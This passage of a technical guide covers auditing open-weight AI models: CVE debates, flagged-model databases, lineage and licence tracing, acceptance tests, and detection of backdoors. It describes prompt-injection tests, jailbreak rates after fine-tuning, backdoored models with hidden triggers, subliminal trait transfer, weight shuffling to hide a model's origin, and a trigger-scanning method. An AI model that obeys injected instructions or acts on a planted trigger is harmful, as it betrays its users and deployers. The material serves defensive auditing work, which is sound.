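| A model gives biased or wrong answers | Usually no, unless they have a security impact |

In unclear cases, people in the field disagree about whether an AI flaw should receive a CVE number. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on this question. By October its AI working group had drafted guidance covering unsafe model loading and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in the applications that use models.

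NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that assigning a CVE identifier to a model is usually a mistake. If a malicious pickle file runs code, the fault lies with the format and the library, and switching to a safer format fixes the problem. If an attacker extracts training data or gets a forbidden answer, the model is working as designed, and the application should have limited access or filtered the output. NVIDIA also asks whether a CVE would help users of one particular model or only restate that an attack works on all models. It makes one exception, for weights with a deliberately planted backdoor, because users can identify and track the compromised file.

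NVIDIA's argument is persuasive for attacks that work on nearly every model. An advisory warning that a language model might follow malicious instructions would not help anyone choose between models. But some flaws that NVIDIA considers the application's responsibility differ between models. If one model has memorised a company's password and reveals it on request, its users need to know, even though other models can also memorise data. NVIDIA's view that CVEs are for fixable weaknesses also fits poorly with the current rules, which recommend assigning a CVE number even when no fix exists. NVIDIA also has an interest in the outcome because it publishes models.

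*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) explores whether trained models could have their own CVEs. In principle they could, because a trained model has a defined version, can stay in use for a long time and can be vulnerable. Something similar may already have happened with CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID vulnerability that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

A third option is a separate list. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes "Common Flaws and Exposures", which would cover any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. This could include biased answers, which CVEs mostly leave out. The list would depend on publishers describing the purpose and limits precisely, but many model cards are incomplete, and a publisher could avoid entries by making very few claims about its model.

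### Where to look up a flawed model

The team can write a purl for a model, but no database of model advisories plays the role that OSV plays for packages. The main places to look are these:

- The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open collection of flaws that contributors submit. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023.
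- Protect AI's Insights DB lists models that the company's scanners have flagged. It is far larger, but it mainly covers problems that a scanner can find in files.
- Discussion pages on Hugging Face and GitHub contain many reports that never reach a formal database.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), by the same three researchers as the study of flagged models, used a trained classifier to find 312,868 discussions of security in AI projects on the two sites. Fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number, which suggests that searching for CVEs would miss much of what developers know. The share of flaws without one may differ, because many discussions can concern the same flaw and others may be general questions.

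If a model isn't in any of these places, the auditor can conclude very little. Python packages have a large community of people who look for flaws and publish them in a common format, but few people may ever have examined a particular quantized model.

### How flagged models spread

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues examines what happens to models in Insights DB, the largest of these databases. It calls a model "vulnerable" if the database listed it in January 2026 for any of three threats. Deserialization threats run code when someone loads the model file. Runtime threats run code or unsafe operations while the model is in use. Backdoors are hidden changes to the model's structure that alter its output when a certain input appears. The term includes deliberate attacks as well as files that a scanner flags as unsafe.

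The researchers searched for the 16,977 listed models in four places:

| Place | Listed models found | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 | 111 repositories, with 185 packages |
| Base models of fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Spaces, Hugging Face's hosted web applications | 657 | 1,239 Spaces |

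Most of the packages were container images, which can carry a reference to a model onto a company's servers. One model, a multilingual sentiment classifier, appeared in all four places. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, uses it in a plug-in and publishes container images built from that code. Someone who installs one of these images may not know that the model is involved.

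Fine-tuning seems to pass on these flaws less often than the paper's emphasis suggests. Only 43 of the 419 derived models (about 10%) were on the list. Of the 3,765 listed models that named a base model, only 57 (1.5%) had a base model that was also listed. Most of the flaws therefore either entered when someone made the derived model or went unnoticed in the base model.

The file format explains part of this. Fine-tuning normally loads the old weights and saves them to a new file, so code hidden in the old file isn't automatically copied, although it may run on the fine-tuner's computer. The new model often keeps the old format, and only four of the 24 models made from the sentiment classifier had moved to safetensors. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so the 10% figure could be too low.

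To see how programs use the listed models, the researchers replaced each model's name with a marker in Python files from 817 repositories and traced where the marker went. Some programs passed the name straight to a loading function. Others first stored it in a variable, passed it through their own function, or used it only under certain conditions, such as when no saved copy existed.

The researchers also examined 554 places where programs load a listed model, and judged 553 of them exposed to the flaw. In 272 of these, the program used a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard. In another 261, it left out or switched off an available safeguard, and the remaining 20 involved Keras or TensorFlow. These are cases of risky code, not successful attacks. They include PyTorch calls that don't mention `weights_only`, which newer versions switch on by default, so upgrading PyTorch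 would protect some of these programs.

The list probably contains false alarms. The model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The one with the most derived models is Ultralytics' YOLO11, with 100, and scanners often flag harmless YOLO files. But the search covered only public code, and it would miss a model whose name a program builds at runtime. The study is good evidence that warnings on a hub don't reach the programs that use the models, but weaker evidence of how many of those programs are in danger.

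Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting the warning where developers will see it. Programs built with many different libraries download models through the same few functions, such as Hugging Face's `hf_hub_download()`. If that function checked a list of flagged models and asked for confirmation before downloading one, it could protect many projects at once. With so many false alarms, however, developers might learn to confirm without reading, so the list would need to be accurate.

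### Fixing a model that has no patched version

For a model, the right response depends on where the flaw is:

| Flaw | Possible response | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A library mishandles model files | Upgrade the library | None specific to models |
| The model's file can run code | Get or make a safetensors copy | The repository may still contain unsafe scripts |
| The weights contain a backdoor | Go back to a clean base model or choose another model | The team may be unable to tell whether the replacement is clean |
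| The model behaves unsafely on some inputs | Filter its inputs and outputs, limit its access, or retrain it | Filters miss cases, and retraining can change other behaviour |

Apple could correct Face ID because it controlled both the model and the phones' software updates. The publisher of an open-weight model can upload a corrected version but cannot deliver it to people who have already copied the old one. People who made derived models would also have to repeat their work. In the example project, a correction to the laboratory's original would reach the drafting model only after someone quantized the new weights and the company replaced its file.

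In the meantime, the company could use a VEX statement to record that its product is not affected, for example if the scanner flagged only a model's pickle file and the program loads the safetensors copy. Nguyen and colleagues recommend similar machine-readable records, which would also need to show how a flaw relates to derived models. But a VEX statement has to name a vulnerability, and most flaws in models have no shared identifier. For now, the company can record its decision in its own inventory, with the model's commit, the source of the warning and the date it last checked.

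## Tracing base models, training data and licences

An inventory identifies the models a project runs, but an auditor also has to trace each model's lineage to find problems it may have inherited. A base model may contain a flaw, its licence may forbid commercial use, or its training data may include material used without permission.

### How lineage differs from a library graph

An auditor can draw lineage as a graph of models, with links from each base model to the models made from it by fine-tuning, quantization or merging. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it uses another model's weights, not just the same architecture or code.

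A library dependency graph looks like a model lineage graph, but the libraries in it stay intact. When a project installs cattrs, attrs arrives as a separate package with its own name and version, so a scanner can find it even if nobody declared it. Fine-tuning, quantization and merging change the weights themselves and produce a new file with no separate copy of the base model, and the file's hash can't be used to trace its origin. Adapters are an exception because they stay in their own files and need the base model to run. For other derived models, the auditor has to rely on what the publisher declared or compare the models statistically.

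### The links that publishers declare

On Hugging Face, publishers can name a base model in the model card's metadata. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this metadata to map the whole hub as of 25 June 2025, and found 1,817,398 models and 540,838 declared links to base models. The paper also gives 540,838 as the number of derived models, but each merged model has several links, so the true number of links should be somewhat higher. Fine-tuning, including adapters, produced 79% of the derived models, quantization 19% and merging 2%.

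Only 31% of the models had any declared link, but those models accounted for 88% of downloads. About 80% of families have five models or fewer, while the ten largest contain almost a third of all linked models. The largest family, with 32,554 models, starts from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba.

People also build on derived models, so links form chains. Chen and colleagues counted about a million chains with an average length of six. A merged model has a separate chain through each of its base models, and one model has 65 base models listed, so heavily merged models probably raise the average.

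The longest chain has 40 steps and runs from Command R, a language model from Cohere, to command-r-1-layer, whose name suggests that someone removed the layers one at a time. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) also reports a longest chain of 40 models, and a chain in which 39 models belonged to one account. These are probably all the same chain, in which case it records one person's experiment rather than 40 organisations building on each other's work.

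The graph changes quickly. Over 17 weekly snapshots from March to July 2025, Chen and colleagues recorded an average of 27,311 new models and 6,190 deletions a week. Each week, about 127 of the deleted models were base models, and their removal left 528 models derived from them without a traceable origin. When a team adopts a model, it should therefore save its own copy of the weights, along with the model cards and licences of the model's ancestors.

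Model updates are also hard to follow. About 8% of repositories had a substantial change after the first upload, but only 1,899, or 0.1% of the hub, used the metadata field that points to a newer version. A package scanner can compare an installed version with the latest release, but an auditor checking a model may have to search the publisher's other repositories for a replacement.

### How complete the declared links are

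To check the declarations, Chen and colleagues took 378 models from the most downloaded 10% of text-generation models. Two researchers looked up each model's origin on official websites and in code repositories, and a third settled disagreements.

| What the model card declared | What the researchers found | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A base model | The link was correct | 172 |
| A base model | The link was wrong | 5 |
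| Nothing | The model was derived from another | 79 |
| Nothing | They found no base model | 122 |

Precision is the share of declared links that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose link the publisher declared correctly:

Precision = 172 / 177 = 97.2%

Recall = 172 / (172 + 79) = 172 / 251 = 68.5%

An auditor can usually trust a declared base model but can't treat a blank base-model field as evidence that a model has none. Even Google left the field blank for gemma-2b-it, which it made from its own Gemma 2B. Some wrong links were only partly wrong. One publisher converted a Qwen model to another file format and named the right base model, but labelled the conversion as fine-tuning. Hugging Face offered no label for format conversions.

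Missing links matter more in a long history. If publishers declared each link independently at this rate, a history of six links would be complete about 10% of the time:

0.685⁶ ≈ 0.10

This is only an illustration, because declarations are unlikely to be independent. A publisher may document all or none of the models in a series, depending on how careful it is, which would make complete histories more common than 10%. But the sample contained only popular models, and obscure models in the middle of a chain may have worse records. The average length of six also comes from declared links. A chain with an undeclared link appears in the graph as two shorter ones, so real histories may be longer.

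Far fewer models name a base model across the whole hub, where Stalnaker and colleagues found that 15.4% of 760,460 models did in July 2024. This share doesn't measure recall, because the total includes empty repositories and models that have no base model.

A declared name may also fail to identify a model. Stalnaker and colleagues found 16,477 cases in which a publisher gave a base model's name without the account name. One such name, `roberta-base`, belonged to 39 models besides the well-known one. Another 2,501 declarations matched no model the researchers could find, and publishers listed 675 models as their own base. Hugging Face gives every model a unique internal identifier, but the researchers found no publisher who used it to name a base model.

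*HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) tried to fill such gaps by also reading the hub's listing pages and searching model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". The resulting graph of models and datasets has 402,654 nodes and 462,524 links. An auditor can follow it forwards from a flawed base model to find models that may share the flaw, or backwards from a model in use to find its ancestors.

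The number of derived models an auditor finds depends heavily on which graph they use. For June 2025, HuggingGraph lists 7,544 models derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, while the graph by Chen and colleagues puts 13,725 models in that family. A company that searched only the smaller graph could miss thousands of models.

### Finding a base model from the weights

If a publisher names no base model, or the auditor doubts the one it names, the weights can provide evidence. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a derived model stays much closer to its base than to a separately trained model.

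Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a free tool that makes this comparison without downloading the whole model:

1. The tool reads the file's header and works out which positions to sample. The choice depends only on the layer and its size, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape.
2. It downloads those parts, about 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model.
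3. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models, using four measures. One is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for nearly identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
4. It combines the measures into a probability. It reports a match at 90% or above, and calls anything from 50% to 90% suggestive but not conclusive.

In a test, the tool picked the right base model for all 13 derived models and matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. The test was so small that a tool that misses a fifth of derived models would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. The developers left two difficult cases out of the score. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48, and it gave no verdict on a copy in a compressed format that it couldn't fully read.

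The tool can also read GGUF files, so the company in the example project could use it on the drafting model. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape, so the tool could support the claim that the drafting model came from the laboratory's original. But because rounding weights to 4 bits changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does, the tool couldn't rule out that the third party had also fine-tuned the model.

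*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with a more exact error rate for whether two models were trained independently. A network's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer, can change places without affecting the output, so there is no reason for similar units to be in the same order in two separately trained models. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same order in both. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement in order if the models were independent. An auditor who accepts only p-values below 0.001 would wrongly link about one in a thousand pairs of independent models.

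Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units. A second version first lines up the hidden units of the two models, so it withstands shuffling and works across different architectures. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on 141 independent pairs behaved much like p-values, and its values were near zero for every related pair. It also identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

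A positive result from either version shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both came from a third. The auditor needs release dates or other records to determine this. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the direction of the links using the finding that a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's unusually good fit to the parent's training examples. The method doesn't need the weights, but it needs the probabilities that each model assigns to chosen texts, which a hosted service may not provide.

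Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers without copying any of its weights.

Cisco offers another free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, which compares models' architectures first and their weights if that is inconclusive. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them. Such a tool could therefore help a company reconstruct the history of its own models, as well as check the history a publisher gives for a model.

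The publisher's name is a poor guide to a model's lineage. Cisco (2026) notes that, according to NVIDIA's public documentation, some Nemotron models are built on Alibaba's Qwen weights and others on Meta's Llama weights or NVIDIA's own. A company that avoids a particular developer's models would have to check each Nemotron release.

A similarity score can't be interpreted without scores from unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The result was suspicious because unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. The group's analysis then went offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun it. They describe their own tool's results in terms of statistical consistency with a base model,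 because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

### Recovering the ingredients of a merge

Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the models' weights, so an auditor can sometimes work out the proportions. If the merged models share a base, subtracting the base's weights first makes the calculation much more reliable, because it leaves only the changes from each model's later training.

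Here is a simplified example with two weights:

| Model | First weight | Second weight | Change from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 0.50 | 0.20 | None |
| Model A | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.04 and 0 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 and 0.10 |
| Merged model | 0.524 | 0.24 | 0.024 and 0.04 |

The first weight changed only in model A, and the merged model has 0.024 / 0.04 = 60% of that change. The second changed only in model B, and the merged model has 0.04 / 0.10 = 40% of that change. The merge was therefore 60% A and 40% B. Real models have billions of weights that all change at once, so modelDNA finds the proportions that best fit about half a million sampled weights.

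Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the proportions of the merged models as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the merged models were very similar.

The auditor has to supply the list of possible source models. When the tool's developers gave it a model's more distant ancestors but left out its actual parent, it assigned 44% to one of those ancestors. That figure reflected the models' shared history, even though the model wasn't made directly from that ancestor.

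### Finding a base model from its answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only a model's answers, so it can also work on hosted models. The tester sends the same random, unfinished texts to the suspect model and a possible base model. Similarity is the share of texts for which both choose the same next token, a word or piece of a word:

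Similarity = number of matching tokens / number of texts

Models often agree by chance or because they were trained on similar data, so the tester repeats the comparison with unrelated control models. Suppose a suspect model agrees with the possible base model on 400 of 1,000 texts and with the closest control on 250. The gap of 150 texts is about seven times its standard error, far more than chance would explain. The tester reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible base model more often than with every control, by a statistically significant margin after correcting for multiple comparisons.

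The evaluation used two collections of Hugging Face models, with 100 and 383 derived models. With 3,000 texts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of its reported matches were correct. With more texts, the test found more derived models but also reported more false matches, because it began to detect slight similarities between unrelated models.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of reported matches were correct in the more varied collection. Testing a medical model, for example, requires other medical models as controls, because otherwise similarities common to medical models may look like shared lineage.

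When the tester named one suspected base model in advance, nearly all reported matches were correct. The test is therefore more reliable for checking a specific claim than for searching through many candidates. Both uses were tested only on models with at most 4 billion weights, much smaller than many that companies now use, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model's origin. If a hosted model's base is private, the tester has nothing to compare it with.

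The published error rates aren't directly comparable because each test used different models:

| Test | What it needs | Derived or related models found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Parts of the weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 unrelated pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues, same architecture | Full weights | 69 of 69 pairs | The auditor sets the rate |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to 3,000 texts | 80% to 90% | 5% to 10% of reported matches |

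### Missing training data

Lineage also includes datasets, which are harder to identify than base models. The independence test by Zhu and colleagues is designed to ignore training data, so it counts two models trained separately on the same dataset as independent. If a publisher doesn't name a dataset, none of the tests above will identify it.

Publishers often don't name the datasets used to train their models. In their sample of 378 popular models, Chen and colleagues judged that 371 needed a dataset entry, and 285 of those (76.8%) had none. The 371 seem to include many quantized and merged models, whose makers may not have used any data of their own. But the result was similar for the 41 models marked as fine-tuned, where publishers named a dataset for only 11.

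Less popular models are even less likely to declare a dataset. Stalnaker and colleagues found a declared dataset for 9.9% of all models, compared with 30% of 187 models that were among the most downloaded or most liked. They couldn't match 34,159 dataset declarations to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Some of those datasets may have been deleted or hosted elsewhere, and some declarations probably contained typos.

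Publishers also listed a model in the field for training data in 1,416 cases. This may have been a mistake, or they may have trained on that model's answers. HuggingGraph seems to have a similar problem. Its most used "dataset", with 1,093 models, is called Mistral-v0.1, and others in its top ten also have the names of well-known models. Its counts of models per dataset are therefore unreliable.

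Even a named dataset may need further tracing, because many datasets combine older ones. The licence information for SlimPajama-627B, for instance, refers users to the sources it draws on. Airoboros-2.2.1 comes with a warning that much of its text came from OpenAI's GPT-4, whose terms restrict the training of competing models. An auditor should record the datasets named at each step of the lineage and write "not disclosed" where none are named, so that nobody later mistakes missing information for a finding of no problems.

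### How licence terms pass to derived models

A model's licence sets out what others may do with the model. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, mainly require users to keep the copyright notices. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, typically require derived works to use the same or compatible terms. Some Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use (marked "NC") or sharing altered versions (marked "ND").

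Other licences were written for models. Meta's Llama 3 licence has special terms for products with more than 700 million monthly users and requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama 3". It allows fine-tuning but, according to Stalnaker and colleagues, forbids using the model's outputs to train a competing model. An auditor therefore needs to know which model a developer started from and how they made the derived model.

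Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid certain harmful uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found them on 12.1% of models and open-source licences on 61.5%. Publishers have added, removed and reworded RAIL clauses, so two of these licences can forbid different things, and the auditor has to read the text of each one as well as its label.

If a derived model is a derivative work under copyright law, its maker generally can't cancel the base model's licence terms. The maker can choose terms for their own contribution, but users also have to follow the original ones. The law is unclear on how far this applies to model weights, because most of these licences were written for software or creative works. A cautious company would assume that the original terms carry over unless a lawyer advises otherwise.

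Many models have no stated licence. The licence field was blank for 28.3% of the popular models that Chen and colleagues sampled, and for 62.2% of all models in the earlier data from Stalnaker and colleagues. When the field is blank, the licence usually isn't stated elsewhere either. Stalnaker and colleagues searched the pages of 100 popular models without a licence tag and found a licence for only 16, mostly through a link to GitHub.

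A filled-in licence field can also be uninformative. Of 25 randomly chosen models listed under the licence "other", ten had an empty model card, and two more had an empty licence file.

### Restrictions that disappear along the chain

Stalnaker and colleagues compared the licences of base and derived models across 274,104 relationships. The licences differed in 66,460 of them (24%). In 19,435 cases the base model had a licence and the derived model had none, and in 36,441 both had licences but with no overlap. Some of these replacements matter much more than others:

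| Base model's licence | Derived model's licence | Cases | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY-NC | Apache 2.0 | 11,001 | Drops the ban on commercial use |
| Apache 2.0 | CC BY-NC | 7,427 | Usually none, if the original notices remain |
| CC BY-NC | CC BY | 1,444 | Drops the ban on commercial use |
| CC BY-NC-ND | CC BY-NC | 1,180 | The original licence may forbid sharing the derived model at all |

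Changes from CC BY-NC to Apache 2.0 make up 30% of the complete replacements, or about 17% of all the differences. These are possible violations, since a publisher may have obtained separate permission. But a company that reads only the derived model's Apache label could break the original developer's terms by putting the model into a paid product.

Stalnaker and colleagues also report that only 14.2% of models under the Llama 3 licence had names beginning with "llama3". The figure probably overstates the problem, because the count seems to leave out hyphenated names such as "Llama-3". About 73% had "llama" somewhere in their names.

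*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, found the same general direction. When licences change along a lineage, they tend to move from commercial or restrictive terms towards permissive and copyleft ones. If makers of derived models only added their own terms, restrictions should build up along the chain instead.

Merging models adds another difficulty, because the components may have different licences. One merged model on Hugging Face lists both Apache 2.0 and CC BY-NC. Stalnaker and colleagues traced each licence to a different component and concluded that users probably have to follow both. Hugging Face's metadata can't show that both licences apply, so a user might think they can choose the more permissive one.

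Licence terms also disappear when developers put models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models, 364,000 datasets and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the application had a permissive licence that left out the model's restrictions. The paper calls this systemic non-compliance, but some cases may be harmless. A project's licence may cover only its own code, and a program that downloads a model when it starts doesn't distribute the weights. Users may still assume that the permissive licence covers everything the program needs.

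Software can find many of these conflicts automatically. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses, and report that it can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. The prototype can only work with declared licences and links, so it would miss a conflict that comes from an undeclared base model.

The support assistant in the example project is a commercial product, so the company should read the laboratory's licence for the original drafting model and the licences of any earlier base models. If any of these licences forbids commercial use, the company needs permission from that model's owner or a different drafting model, even if the third party's page for the GGUF file lists the licence as Apache 2.0.

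## Testing how a model behaves

The drafting model in the example project could have clean files, a valid signature, a complete lineage and a suitable licence, and still write answers that promise customers refunds the company doesn't give. The team has to run the model and read its answers to check for this.

A routine library audit does not include testing how a package behaves. If no advisory matches the package, the team assumes that it does what its documentation describes. Anyone who doubts this can read the source code and find, for example, the line that decides when to issue a refund. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so reading them all would not show how the model answers an angry customer.

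File scanners don't detect harmful behaviour that a model has learned, because that behaviour exists only in the model's weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

### An acceptance test

An acceptance test is a fixed set of inputs with pass marks that a model must reach before the team uses it. The publisher's results can rarely replace this test. Of the 378 popular models that Chen and colleagues sampled, 82.8% had no performance figures on their model cards, and a score on general questions would be weak evidence of how well a model handles this company's tickets.

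For the drafting model, the test could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the test | What the team runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own tasks | 300 past tickets, without customers' personal details | Staff accept at least 90% of the drafts, and none promises a false refund |
| Safety | 200 requests that the assistant should refuse, such as for another customer's address | At most two harmful answers |
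| Prompt injection | 200 tickets with hidden instructions, such as to add a link to the reply | At most four successes |
| Comparison with the base model | The same 700 inputs, using the laboratory's original | The quantized copy scores at most three points worse on any part |

Comparing the third party's copy with the original model shows whether quantization, or anything else the third party did to the weights, made the model worse. If the original fails on the same tickets, a different copy won't help. The safety part of the test also needs some harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass.

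The team should set the pass marks before it sees any results, because engineers who have already built a product around a model can easily find excuses for a score just below the mark. The test should use the same model file, chat template, instructions and settings as the finished product.

The team also needs to grade the model's answers consistently. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study of tampered models, counted some failures by matching a single word and used a language model to judge others, such as a hostile tone. Automatic judges make mistakes, so staff should check a sample of the verdicts. If the team changes the judge, it should grade the old model's answers again, because a stricter judge may make the new model look worse than the old one.

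Any change to the version, quantization, provider or chat template calls for a new test run. A hosted model also needs regular tests when nothing seems to have changed. Chen and colleagues recommend that people who make derived models run these tests automatically before each release. Practitioners they interviewed said that full benchmark testing costs more than most users can afford. Testing a few hundred well-chosen inputs costs much less but limits what the team can conclude.

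### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the model drafts replies to all 300 tickets and never promises a false refund. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the company answers 2,000 tickets a day, the test is consistent with as many as 20 false promises a day. The team would need 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

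The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Thirty rewordings of each of ten tickets give much less information than 300 separate tickets. For prompt injection, the bound covers only attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can try other kinds.

### How fine-tuning, quantization and merging change the risks

For their ICSE 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues ran risk tests on 105 pairs, each consisting of a base model and a model derived from it. They measured three things:

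- Hallucination, meaning output that the source text doesn't support, on 10,000 news passages.
- Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, with 520 test cases.
- Prompt injection, with 4,900 test cases.

Of the 105 pairs, 75 involved fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while parameter-efficient tuning trains only a small number, often in an adapter. The table gives the median change from base to derived model in percentage points, with the range in brackets where the paper reports one. A positive number means more risk.

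| Type of fine-tuning | Pairs | Hallucination | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | −6 (−21 to +7) | −3 (−15 to +36) | +22 (+16 to +36) |
| Parameter-efficient | 16 | 0 (−1 to 0) | −4 (−9 to +1) | 0 (−8 to +3) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0 | −2 | +11 |

The paper concludes that full fine-tuning amplifies risks. The medians support this for prompt injection but not for hallucination or jailbreaks, although jailbreaks rose sharply in some models. One possible reason is that full fine-tuning often makes a model better at following instructions, including an attacker's. (The paper's formula for the hallucination rate counts faithful passages, but its text treats a higher rate as worse, so the formula is probably a slip.)

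Parameter-efficient tuning looks safer here, but the two groups contain different models with different training data, so the method may not be the cause. The prompt injection results also included outliers. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that parameter-efficient tuning could preserve, worsen or improve safety. Llama models held up best, while Gemma models got worse in all 11 safety categories. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. A derived model therefore needs its own test, even if its maker is honest and careful.

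Chen and colleagues compared four base models with versions quantized to 8, 4 and 2 bits. At 8 and 4 bits, the jailbreak and injection rates mostly stayed close to the base model's. Hallucination generally rose as the number of bits fell, especially in two small models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights. The paper's introduction reports more jailbreaks at 2 bits, but its detailed results describe sudden drops in both jailbreaks and injections. A drop may not mean the model is safer, since a badly degraded model may be unable to follow any instructions. The company's 4-bit drafting model is probably close to the original, but four base models are too few to rely on.

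Merging was the least predictable. The eight merged models' rates were rarely near the average of their two or three base models, and were usually close to those of either the safest or the riskiest one. Someone who has tested only one of the base models therefore knows little about the merged model.

All these comparisons cover a single step. The researchers also checked six longer chains and found mostly the same patterns.

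### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what an attacker chose. The 300 past tickets almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the 1% bound applies only to ordinary tickets. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every ticket they send.

General benchmarks don't reveal much either. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, for testing detection methods. The models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of clean models' accuracy. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10%, and the researchers suggest watching it for signs of tampering. But they could compare each model with a clean version trained on the same harmless data. A team that downloads a model has no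 such version to compare it with, and legitimate fine-tuning might also change the score.

Models can also pick up traits from training data that looks unrelated to those traits. In the original 2025 experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and others told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes became fond of cats too. Researchers have seen this in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a Qwen model and a Gemma model. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of parameter-efficient tuning.

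Someone who read the training data would have found only numbers. An auditor should therefore record which model generated a dataset, if the publisher discloses it, and test any model trained on that dataset for the generating model's known faults. These tests won't reveal a trait that nobody has noticed in either model.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

Several methods published in 2026 search open-weight models for triggers. The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed at Microsoft relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

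1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes pieces of training data.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It tries each string in a prompt and scores the effect. With a real trigger, the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, its answers become less varied, and they differ from its normal ones.
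4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to ordinary questions.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour.

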